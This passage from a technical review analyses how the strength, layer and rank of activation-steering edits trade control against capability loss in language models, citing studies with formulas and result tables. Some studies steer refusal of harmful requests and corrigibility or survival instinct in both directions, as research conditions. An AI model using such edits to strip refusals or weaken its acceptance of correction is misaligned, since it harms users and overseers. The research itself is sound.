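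However, this is an upper limit on accuracy, so it guarantees a minimum amount of damage at high strength but doesn't guarantee that a weak edit is safe. The limit is also loose. If P₀ = 0.8, ε = 0.1, κ = 0.5 (the largest value Wolf and colleagues obtained) and λσβ = 0.5, it allows an accuracy of 90 per cent with no edit and drops below the original 80 per cent only when r exceeds about 3.1. The case for weak edits therefore depends more on the measured curves than on the theorem.

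Wolf and colleagues measured those curves in Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version towards them, and tested both on MMLU questions in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. The behaviour followed the tanh shape, and the probability of correct answers fell roughly as a parabola. At a coefficient of 2.5, each behaviour had gone from mostly absent to mostly present, while the loss on MMLU was still moderate. The constants agreed less well than the shapes, as fitting the behaviour curves gave a Δλ of 0.5 to 3, whereas measuring it from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

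The third assumption is the most likely to fail, because a steering vector can overlap with a skill that a test requires. Then c isn't zero, and for very weak edits the damage is linear in α. The weak vectors that raised MMLU accuracy in SteerScope are a likely example. One can estimate the linear part by applying the edit at +α and −α and taking half the difference between the two losses. If the linear part is large, halving the strength removes only about half the damage.

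### What happens to each token

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of strength in more detail for difference-of-means vectors. It uses a much simplified language model that has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data. In this model, each context has its own activation, a single matrix turns activations into token scores, and a concept is a fixed set of tokens.

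For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts that don't. In this model, adding the steering vector with strength α simply adds αM(z) to the token's score, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The new probability is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z)e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z')e^{αM(z')}.

Suppose a vector for joy is applied in a context with only three possible next tokens: "happy" with M = 2, "ecstatic" with M = 3 and "table" with M = 0. The last column of the table gives the extra log-loss on text sampled from the original probabilities.

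| Strength | "happy" (%) | "ecstatic" (%) | "table" (%) | Both joy words (%) | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 11 | 49 | 51 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 53 | 39 | 9 | 91 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 33 | 66 | 1 | 99 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 9.31 |

"Happy" becomes more likely up to a strength α of about 1.7, then loses probability to "ecstatic". A token's probability rises only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with α until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that all tokens except those with the highest and lowest M rise and then fall in this way. They also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. There can therefore be a range of strengths at which the concept is prominent and many different words are still likely.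 Above that range, probability concentrates on one or a few tokens, which would explain why strongly steered text repeats itself.

The total probability of the target concept always increases with α and follows a tanh-shaped curve, as in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. For small α, the average log-loss over all contexts rises by

ΔL ≈ ½α² · Var(M),

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that the unedited model considers likely, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term because the model already matches the data, and no small change can improve on a perfect match. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes overall performance worse. Real models don't match their text perfectly, so a small edit can sometimes help. The toxicity edit of Uppaal and colleagues, for instance, slightly improved OPT's predictions of Wikipedia text.

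The formula has the same form as the one Entesari and colleagues use for vectors added just before the output, so here too vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage.

### Where the simple picture fails

The square law holds only at strengths near zero. In the three-token example, doubling the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the extra loss from 0.016 to 0.073 nats, a little more than the expected factor of four. At high strengths, the extra loss grows almost linearly.

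In a real transformer, the damage eventually stops growing with edit strength α, because the model normalises the length of the final activation before computing token scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α increases without limit, the scores approach those for the steering vector alone, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. Once the scores are close to that limit, a stronger edit can do little more damage. A damage curve that levels off at high strength may therefore mean that the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

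The linear law for gain also fails when the target behaviour is rare, as it usually is in concept injection. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 1 per cent and the edit adds 4 to its log-odds. The full edit raises the probability to 36 per cent, but an edit of half the strength raises it to only 7 per cent, about a sixth of the increase. If halving the strength cuts the damage to a quarter, the weaker edit gives less gain per unit of damage. The advice to use weak edits therefore applies best to behaviours that are already fairly common, such as the toxic continuations that GPT-2 medium wrote for nearly half of the prompts in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. For a concept that the model almost never mentions, the best trade-off is at a moderate strength, where the probability rises fastest.

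Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 12 concepts in 11 models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text curved upwards on both sides of zero strength and flattened at high strength. The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted. With the vector for joy at a very high strength, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

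The concept curves were less regular, though they had the predicted shape more often than not. For each strength, the models wrote 32 completions to each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. For some concepts and strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text broke down before the concept became dominant. One curve appeared to rise early because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil. Most of that rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge examples of what not to count.

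They suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss in quality within a set limit.

### A fixed budget for lost accuracy

Raj applied a budget of this kind to Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours tested were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and a preference for coordinating with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour in both directions, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

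Raj rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length m, so the relative strength of an edit is

η = |α|m / r,

where r is the average length of an unedited activation at that layer. This relative strength works like a dose adjusted for body weight. Equal doses needn't have equal effects, however. At η = 0.2, steering one behaviour changed the probability of another by 0.006 to 0.036 on average, depending on the layer.

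Raj chose the layer only by its effect on the behaviour. From a grid of coefficients between −2 and 2, Raj took the one with the largest gain that stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points lost on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag. Raj then tested the edit unchanged on new questions. To pass, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its gain had to exclude zero, and the lower end of the interval for each benchmark had to stay within the budget.

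| Budget (points) | Combinations with a usable edit | Survived the new test | Survival rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8 |

In the remaining combinations, no coefficient gave a gain within the budget, so the procedure left the model unedited. With the 1-point budget, only 9 of the 56 combinations ended with a confirmed edit.

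The average gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still had a confirmed effect on the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the accuracy limit. With the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 edits had a confirmed effect and 44 stayed within the limit. At that budget, 12 of 14 edits survived in Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 in Mistral.

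Some of the failures with the strictest budget are probably statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit changes 4 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. It has done no net damage, but the lower end of the confidence interval lies about 1 point below the measured change. The edit would therefore fail a 1-point limit about half the time on that benchmark alone, but would almost never fail a 3-point limit. Selection adds to the problem because the procedure looks for the strongest edit that just passes, which favours edits that scored well by chance on the selection questions.

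### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the edits chosen with the 3-point budget on tasks that were not used to select them. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63 per cent on average, or about 0.06 nats per token, which is similar to the cost of the toxicity edits of Uppaal and colleagues. Stronger edits, as measured by η, increased log-loss more, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over all conditions and between 0.56 and 0.91 within each model. We can't tell from a rank correlation whether the damage grew with the square of the strength.

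Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, far more than the budget allowed on the protected tests. The decrease was statistically supported in only 14 of the 56 conditions, but the test had just 64 questions, too few to measure the effect of a single condition precisely. Each question was worth 1.6 points, and if an edit changes a fifth of the answers, the 95 per cent interval extends about 11 points on either side. The average is better evidence, although the conditions for each model share the same questions and unedited run. A few very large losses may account for much of the average loss. In Llama 3.1, the correlation between edit strength and loss is 0.82 for the raw values but only 0.49 for the ranks.

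Answer length may explain why GSM8K scores fell more. The edit applies to every token from the start of the answer. An MMLU answer is one letter, but a GSM8K solution runs to many tokens, and an early mistake can make later steps wrong.

### Random directions at the same dose

Random and label-shuffled vectors of the same length as the steering vector had almost no effect on the seven behaviours, but they may also disturb the model less than the steering vector does. Raj therefore added a stricter comparison, scaling random directions until they changed the model's predictions on 48 unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, to within 10 per cent. The scaling achieved this match in about 95 per cent of attempts. Raj compared each of the 109 distinct edits that the procedure had selected with 20 vectors of each kind. The figures below pool Raj's results for the four models.

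| Vector | Matched to the steering vector in | Average gain | Edits that beat the comparison range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | – | 0.124 | – |
| Random direction | Length | 0.001 | 96 |
| Shuffled labels | Length and examples | 0.001 | 72 |
| Random direction, rescaled | Effect on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84 |

(An edit beats the comparison range if its gain exceeds the 97.5th percentile for its 20 vectors.)

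Random edits that disturbed the model's predictions just as much had almost no effect on the target behaviour, so disruption alone doesn't produce control. But all three comparisons measure only gain, so they don't show whether a random vector of the same length would have reduced accuracy less.

Vectors built from shuffled labels were the hardest comparison to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where only 53 per cent of the edits beat them. Swapping labels at random makes the pair differences largely cancel, and rescaling then magnifies the small remainder to full length. This remainder probably lies along the main axes on which the pairs differ, with a random sign, so single vectors can have sizeable effects in either direction that average to zero.

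### From multiple choice to written answers

For sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, Raj also had the models write answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, again with the edits chosen under the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, and was not told which edit had produced the answer.

| Behaviour | Edit to reduce it | No edit | Edit to increase it |
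|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that the edits could both increase and reduce. The refusal vector could reduce refusal but not increase it. Both hallucination edits made the models hallucinate slightly more, including the one meant to stop hallucination. The similar effects of these opposite edits suggest that they disrupted the models generally, even though their benchmark losses were within the allowed limit.

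In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 answers with reduced refusal and 5 of the 24 with increased hallucination had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded these prompts before scoring, so the table leaves out the worst failures. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

Gains can also shrink on a new subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine cases with a confirmed gain on the original subject, the median share of the gain that carried over was 46.5 per cent. If the damage stays the same, the edit then does about twice as much damage per point of gain.

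### Flat perplexity at moderate strength

Perplexity often seems to stay flat up to some edit strength and then rise sharply. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted the models to judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "all things that have fins live in the desert" and "dolphins have fins" validly imply that dolphins live in the desert.

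Their edit uses a small trained network at each of five or six layers instead of a closed-form formula. Each network takes the activation h and predicts ĥ, the activation the model would have if letters replaced the content words, as in "All X need Y". The edit then mixes the two as (1 − α)h + αĥ, with α rising from zero at the start of the argument to its full value at the last token. Because α is a mixing fraction, it equals Raj's relative strength only if the distance from h to ĥ equals the length of h.

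The best edit strengths for reasoning were between about 0.4 and 0.6. They raised perplexity on web text in ten languages by at most 5 per cent, and increases above 10 per cent appeared only at 0.8 and higher. This apparent threshold could also come from a square law, which gives nearly the same curve. If perplexity is 5 per cent higher at 0.6, the law predicts increases of 9 per cent at 0.8 and 15 per cent at 1.0.

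Perplexity rose only slightly, but the model still lost knowledge. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell more on factual subjects such as geography and biology than on formal logic and abstract algebra. Maraia and colleagues expected this because the edit suppresses the content of the text in favour of its logical form. The edit strength was the same for both groups, so the difference comes from what the edit removes.

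*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used difference-of-means vectors on models that reason in writing before they answer. The vectors raised the perplexity of generated text in 9 of 12 settings, and here too the spikes were typically at the larger coefficients. The vectors may also have damaged the text in the other three settings, since repetitive loops can lower perplexity.

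When an edit acts at several layers, its strength has to be measured as the total across them. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when every layer had the same coefficient, the strongest layer-selection methods raised perplexity steeply from three layers upwards. Perplexity stayed flat when the coefficient shrank as more layers were edited, keeping the total added magnitude roughly constant. Flat perplexity can also mean that an edit is too weak to have its intended effect, as happened with one of the layer-selection methods in the same study.

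## How layer choice and subspace rank change the damage

The choice of layers and, for a projection, the number of directions removed can matter as much as the strength of an edit. When Uppaal and colleagues applied their toxicity projection to the upper layers of GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell by 21 points. Applying it to the lower layers instead raised toxicity by 27 points and perplexity by nearly a third.

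### Why depth matters

An edit changes the input to every layer above it. If it adds a small change δ to the activation after layer ℓ, the final activation changes by approximately J_ℓδ, with

J_ℓ = (I + B_L) … (I + B_{ℓ+2})(I + B_{ℓ+1}),

where L is the number of layers and B_m describes how the output of layer m responds to a small change in its input. Each factor can lengthen the change, shorten it or turn it in a new direction, and an early edit passes through more factors than a late one. If every layer of a 24-layer model lengthened a change by 5 per cent, a change made after layer 1 would triple by the end, while one made after layer 20 would grow by about a fifth.

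Uppaal and colleagues cite earlier research in which lower layers process shallow features and higher layers process meaning. An edit in the lower layers can therefore disturb syntax before the model has represented the target property. At the other extreme, a steering vector added after the last layer only raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount, apart from the effect of normalisation, and no layer remains to fit the favoured word into the sentence. Middle layers partly avoid both problems. Raj chose layers by their effect on the behaviour, which led to roughly 35 to 52 per cent of the depth in three models and a deeper layer in Qwen2.5.

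Adding a vector of fixed length is also a stronger edit at some layers than at others. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that activation length in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew rapidly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose sharply near the output. Moving the same vector to an earlier layer therefore increases its strength relative to the activations, and comparisons between layers that don't correct for this confuse the effect of the layer with the effect of a stronger edit. A projection adjusts for activation length automatically, because it removes a component in proportion to its size.

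### Moving the toxicity edit through GPT-2

Uppaal and colleagues tried five ranges of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The changes in nats are calculated from their perplexities.

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Change, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 | – |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 | +0.26 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 | +0.01 |
| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 | +0.02 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 | +0.09 |
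| 1–24 | 49.80 | 46.25 | +0.44 |

(The figures for layers 15 to 24 match the main results, although the paper also gives 11 as the starting layer for GPT-2.)

The number of edited layers can't explain these differences, because four of the five ranges contain 10 or 11 layers. Of those four, the lowest range did by far the most damage and made the model more toxic. At those layers, the directions along which toxic and non-toxic texts differ most may have little to do with toxicity, so the projection would remove ordinary information. The edit without centring also broke the model but lowered its toxicity score, so a damaged model's score can rise or fall.

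Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing the higher layers reduces toxicity best while preserving perplexity, but the table only partly supports this. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the largest reduction, but editing layers 10 to 20 gave three quarters of that reduction with a quarter of the rise in log-perplexity. Some of the smaller rise is expected from a weaker edit. If damage grows with the square of the toxicity reduction, scaling up the edit to layers 10 to 20 to match the largest reduction would raise log-perplexity by about 0.04 nats, still less than half the 0.09 from editing layers 15 to 24. For GPT-2, editing the middle-to-upper layers may therefore do less damage for the same reduction in toxicity than editing the top ones.

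### How edits at several layers add up

Editing several layers changes the final activation by approximately the sum of the separate changes, Σ J_ℓδ_ℓ, as long as each one is small. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by editing layers 11 to L together, for each L up to 24, and recording the changes in probability for the most affected tokens. They then edited one layer at a time and summed the changes, and the two totals nearly agreed. Each extra layer made toxic tokens a little less likely and frequent tokens a little more likely, with stronger effects from later layers.

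When edits at two layers have additive effects on token probabilities, their combined damage still depends on how similar their changes to the final activation are. Suppose each edit alone does 0.01 nats of damage. If both produce the same change in the final activation, the combined change is twice as long and does 0.04 nats of damage under the square law. If the two changes are unrelated, the damage adds up to 0.02 nats.

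Spreading an edit over many layers can reduce the damage, possibly because damage grows with the square of the unintended change at each layer. If an edit of fixed total strength is divided equally among n layers, the intended effects all point the same way and still add up to the full effect. Each layer's unintended change does 1/n² as much damage as the undivided edit would, so if these changes are unrelated across layers, the total damage falls to 1/n. With ten layers, it would fall to a tenth. In SteerScope, A-PSR reduced fluency much less when it acted on all layers than when it acted on layer 20 alone, which fits this explanation. But A-PSR learns its directions, and nobody has checked whether the unintended changes are unrelated.

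The GPT-2 results in the table allow a rough check of whether the effects of editing separate layer ranges add up. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity by 26.6 points and editing layers 15 to 24 lowered it by 21.2, so additive effects would give a rise of 5.5 points for both together. Editing all 24 layers raised it by 1.8 points. The two separate edits raised log-perplexity by a total of 0.35 nats, while the full edit raised it by 0.44. These numbers suggest that the effects on toxicity roughly add, while the damage to fluency exceeds the sum. The evidence is weak because the full edit also includes layers 11 to 14 and its perplexity varied between runs by more than the 0.09-nat gap.

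### Layers where the classes lie on opposite sides of zero

Dang and Ngo choose layers from the activations. They compute the difference of class means at every layer and keep the direction d that is most similar, on average, to those of the other layers. They then edit a layer only if the two class means lie on opposite sides of zero along d:

(dᵀμ⁺)(dᵀμ⁻) < 0.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two classes were both near zero in the early layers, clearly separated in the middle layers, and still separated, though less clearly, in the late layers.

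The edit rotates each activation within a plane that contains d and one perpendicular direction:

h' = Rh, with R = I − QQᵀ + Q R_θ Qᵀ,

where the columns of Q are the two directions and R_θ turns the plane by an angle θ. Since R is a fixed matrix, this is an affine edit with b = 0, and it changes two directions.

The two classes were harmful and harmless requests, and the edit changed whether the model refused. Dang and Ngo compared it with two rotations based on *Angular Steering*. One rotates all activations at every layer, and the adaptive version rotates only those that already point towards the feature. They also tested directional ablation, which projects out a single direction. They ran each method at the setting with the largest effect on the target behaviour. The table shows average accuracy over four tests of 100 questions each: ARC (science), GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande.

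| Model | No edit | Rotation, every layer | Adaptive rotation | Directional ablation | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.0 | 28.5 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.8 | 8.3 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.5 | 0.3 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
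| Gemma-2-2B | 58.3 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.3 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

(The table leaves out activation addition. Its printed scores match those for rotation at every layer exactly in six of the eight models, so it may not be an independent comparison.)

Selective Steering lost less than 2 points in every model, while rotation at every layer lost between 6.5 and 78. Selective Steering also kept perplexity below a threshold of 2.0 at all 36 angles tested in all eight models, whereas the other rotations often exceeded it, especially in the smaller models. Repetitive text can have low perplexity too, but Dang and Ngo checked for repetition by measuring how far the text could be compressed. Selective Steering came first or second on this measure in every model.

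They attribute the failures of the older rotations partly to distorted activation lengths. But the formula they give for those rotations preserves length, because it replaces the part of the activation in the plane with another vector of the same length in that plane. The two methods differ in that the older rotation sets each activation's angle in the plane to θ, while theirs adds θ to that angle. Take two activations whose parts in the plane are (3, 4) and (5, 0), with θ = 90 degrees. The older rotation turns both parts into (0, 5), while the new one gives (−4, 3) and (0, 5). All of these have length 5, but the older rotation erases the difference between the two activations in the plane, as a projection would.

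Selective Steering therefore differs from rotation at every layer in two ways, and the table can't separate their effects. Dang and Ngo report that performance drops dramatically when they remove either the layer rule or their form of rotation, so layer choice probably explains only part of the gain. Directional ablation also shows that an edit can act throughout the model without breaking it. It lost at most 3.5 points, though it changed the target behaviour less than Selective Steering did in all eight models.

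The layer rule is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on where zero lies, not on how far apart the classes are. Class means of 4 and 6 along d fail the test, while means of −0.1 and 0.1 pass it. The rule may work because classes whose means have opposite signs share less of their activation content along d. When both means are large and have the same sign, most of that content is common to both classes, and rotating it disturbs something the model uses in all text.

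### Layers where the output responds most

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) add difference-of-means vectors for the Big Five personality traits. To choose a layer for each trait, they apply a weak edit at every layer on neutral prompts and pick the layer where the next-token probabilities change most. For each new prompt, they also find the layer where the edit changes the token scores most. Their hybrid method weights the fixed layer at 0.8 and the prompt-dependent layer at 0.2.

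A language model scored each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in score between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, averaged over the five traits.

| Layers edited | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and prompt-dependent | 2.64 | 2.80 |
| Fixed only | 1.47 | 2.06 |
| Prompt-dependent only | 0.98 | 1.60 |

(The paper prints 1.8 for the last Gemma figure, but its own five trait scores average 1.6.)

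If effects added up as they did in GPT-2, a mixture with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give Llama a separation of about 1.4, close to that of the fixed layer alone. The measured value is nearly twice that and exceeds the sum of the two single-layer results. Either edits at the two layers strongly reinforce each other, or the total strength wasn't the same in the three conditions.

Bhandari and colleagues give benchmark scores only for the hybrid, so we can't rule out that its extra control came with more damage. The next table shows how the hybrid affects MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores across ten edits per model, two for each trait.

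| Model | MMLU, average change | MMLU, worst | ARC, average change | ARC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −6 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.0 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.0 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −6 |

The average losses are small, but some individual edits caused larger ones. Steering Ministral towards neuroticism, for example, lowered its ARC score by 9 points. The Llama figures for ARC are less precise than they appear. Bhandari and colleagues mention 500 questions, but every Llama score is an even whole number, as it would be with 50 questions. A 2-point change may therefore reflect a single answer.

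In one study, giving the prompt-dependent layer more than 30 per cent of the edit significantly reduced both control and general capability. The study's rule for selecting layers may be the reason. A large change in the output on neutral prompts is close to what FishBack counts as unintended change, so the rule could favour layers where the vector disturbs unrelated text. The rule may also favour layers where activations are short, because the vector has the same length at every layer. Choosing the layer with the largest trait effect per unit of change on neutral text would avoid both problems.

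The fluency scores aren't a reliable measure of how much harm the edits did. The prompt printed for the fluency judge is about how strongly the response shows the trait, which must be a mistake, since the fluency and trait scores differ widely. The trait and the damage are also sometimes hard to tell apart. One reply steered towards low conscientiousness starts out sounding like a plausible lazy student and ends in a string of broken exclamations, which a judge could easily read as carelessness.

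These results don't show which selection rule is better, because Dang and Ngo used different behaviours, edits and models from Bhandari and colleagues, and neither team tested the other's rule.

### How much of an activation a projection removes

The number of directions in a projection says little about the size of the change. A better measure is the share of the activations' energy that the projection removes, where energy means average squared length. For an activation h and a projection matrix P, the removed part is Ph. Since PᵀP = P, its squared length is

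‖Ph‖² = hᵀPh = tr(Phhᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over many activations replaces hhᵀ with the second-moment matrix Σ = E[hhᵀ], and the share is

E‖Ph‖² / E‖h‖² = tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ).

(Σ stood for the covariance matrix in the formulas for LEACE and mean matching. The covariance would be the wrong matrix here, because it ignores the mean. If every activation has the value 20 along some direction, the variance there is zero, but projecting the direction out still removes 20 from each activation.)

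If the energy is spread evenly, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and removing k of D directions removes k/D of the energy. Removing two of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 directions would then remove 0.2 per cent. In a second case, one direction holds 60 per cent of the energy and the other 1,023 share the rest equally. The last column of the table gives the square root of the share of energy removed, which is the size of the change relative to the activation. Raj calls this quantity relative strength.

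| Directions removed | Share of energy (%) | Relative size of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1,024, energy spread evenly | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 of 4,096, energy spread evenly | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 2 ordinary ones, when another holds 60% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| The one that holds 60% | 60 | 0.77 |

A rank-1 edit that removes a dominant direction can therefore be a far bigger change than a rank-10 edit. The mean activation is the obvious candidate for such a direction. Removing it broke GPT-2 in the run without centring.

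The formula also explains why removing random directions, as a control, does so little damage. Averaged over all orientations, P equals k/D times the identity matrix, so a random projection removes on average a share k/D of the energy, however unevenly that energy is spread. A fairer control would use unrelated directions with the same tr(PΣ) as the edit being tested.

The damage depends on how sensitive the output is to the removed directions, as well as on their share of the energy. Under FishBack's approximation, removing Ph does about ½hᵀPGPh nats of damage, where G holds the sensitivities. If one direction has 4 per cent of the energy and a sensitivity of 1, while another has 0.5 per cent and a sensitivity of 20, removing the second does two and a half times as much damage. The energy share takes little compute to calculate from stored activations, but Uppaal and colleagues don't report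 it for ProFS, so it's unknown whether it would have predicted the rises in perplexity.

### How ProFS chooses its rank

To estimate the rank, Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNot, a statistical method that computes a threshold for the singular values. The traditional method is to plot the singular values in descending order and look for the "elbow" where they level off, which they considered too subjective and unreliable for high-dimensional vectors. They ran ScreeNot at each layer on 50 pairs, with an upper limit of 10 directions. It most often gave a rank of 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5. They then chose the final rank by cross-validation, which gave 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for the four larger models.

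They acknowledge that ScreeNot finds the rank that gives the best reconstruction of the data matrix, which may not match the number of toxic directions. The rank for the larger models also equals the upper limit they set, and they report no toxicity or perplexity figures for other ranks. In Mistral, a rank of 5 might have removed as much toxicity with less damage, or a rank of 20 might have removed more.

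Because the singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, the energy removed is a sum with one term per direction:

tr(PΣ) = v₁ᵀΣv₁ + … + v_kᵀΣv_k.

Each extra direction removed adds its own term to the damage. The singular values rank directions by how much the pairs differ along them, not by their energy in ordinary text, so a later direction can be the most damaging to remove. The damage also depends on what the direction encodes. At layer 14 of GPT-2, ranks above 2 start to remove subject matter. A second sample of 500 pairs gave the same pattern, with "religions", "ideologies" and "philosophies" among the top tokens of the fourth vector. At layer 16, the third vector still has sexual terms, mixed with "nearby" and "adjoining". The fourth has "additional", "manually", "instructions" and "afterwards", so removing it could make it harder for the model to explain a procedure.

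The right rank seems to differ between neighbouring layers, but ProFS uses one rank for the whole model. Uppaal and colleagues warn that such methods are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors and that a poor choice can drastically reduce a model's capabilities.

In the personality study, Bhandari and colleagues also choose a rank, but for an edit that adds a vector. Before steering, they project their five trait directions onto their main axes of variation to remove noise. Three axes account for 93 to 96 per cent of the variance in the four models they list, so they conclude that personality occupies a low-rank subspace. These percentages overstate the evidence, because five vectors can vary around their average along at most four axes. Three axes would account for 75 per cent even if the five directions were perpendicular and equally long. Steering became much less effective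 when they forced all the trait directions to be perpendicular, so some of the overlap between traits seems to help the vectors work.

### Editing single heads and neurons

Choosing whole layers is a coarse way to locate an edit, because each layer contains many components. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons instead. For a component with output weights W, they compute a difference-of-means vector v for the surrounding block and add a rank-1 matrix to the weights:

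ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ, with k = Wᵀv,

where the hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1. The vector v̂ sets the direction of the change in the output, k̂ determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength. Substituting k gives

W + ΔW = (I + c v̂v̂ᵀ)W, with c = λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖.

With c = −1, this is exactly the rank-1 ProFS edit. Steer2Edit generalises this projection by giving each component its own c, which can weaken or strengthen what the component writes along v.

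The strength depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The settings ρ and α control the total size of the edit and how many components it changes. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.8, components with |g| below 0.32 stay unchanged, a component with g = 0.40 gets λ = 1, and a component with g = −0.36 gets λ = −0.5.

For safety and truthfulness, the largest edits were on a few attention heads, which for safety were mostly in later layers. For shortening a model's written reasoning, they were spread over many MLP neurons in many layers. CAA at a single layer, one third of the way through the model, barely shortened the reasoning. The best depth therefore probably depends on the target behaviour.

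Sun and colleagues also tested other choices of k while keeping the output direction v. One variant sets k to the component's average input, and another sets it to the input pattern that W amplifies most. Both align the edit with the component's dominant patterns instead of the target. When aimed at truthfulness, such edits kept the models' utility but raised truthfulness only slightly. On safety, however, the average-input variant scored 0.827 out of 1, slightly more than the full method's 0.807. The full method had the best average product of target score and utility across all three behaviours.

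The average-input variant probably behaves much like a steering vector. If all inputs share a large average, kᵀh is nearly the same for every token, so the component adds nearly the same vector each time. Adding a constant vector may be enough to produce refusals, but not to change only the false answers. The comparison applies mainly to attention heads, because an MLP neuron's input is a single number, which leaves almost no options for k.

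These variants have good utility, even though removing a dominant direction causes damage, because the dominant pattern only determines when the edit acts. The edit still changes the output only along v.

### Layer, rank and strength together

The approximations above combine into one formula. If an edit removes a fraction λ of the component in the subspace P_ℓ at each edited layer ℓ, and the unintended changes at different layers are unrelated, the damage is roughly

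½λ² Σ_ℓ tr(P_ℓ G_ℓ P_ℓ Σ_ℓ),

where the first Σ_ℓ is a sum over layers and the second is the second-moment matrix at layer ℓ. Strength enters through λ², rank through P_ℓ, and depth through the sensitivities G_ℓ and the energies Σ_ℓ. If all directions had equal energy and sensitivity, doubling the rank would double the damage, and reducing λ by about 30 per cent would cancel the increase. The formula treats G_ℓ as constant and holds only for small edits, so it can't describe a projection that removes most of an activation.

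Existing experiments test only parts of this.

| Study | Layers compared | Rank | Strength | Damage reported for the compared settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Five ranges | 2 throughout | Full projection | Perplexity |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Three selection rules | One added vector | One setting per model | None |
| Dang and Ngo | One rule against all layers | 2 throughout | 36 angles | Perplexity at each angle, benchmarks at the best |
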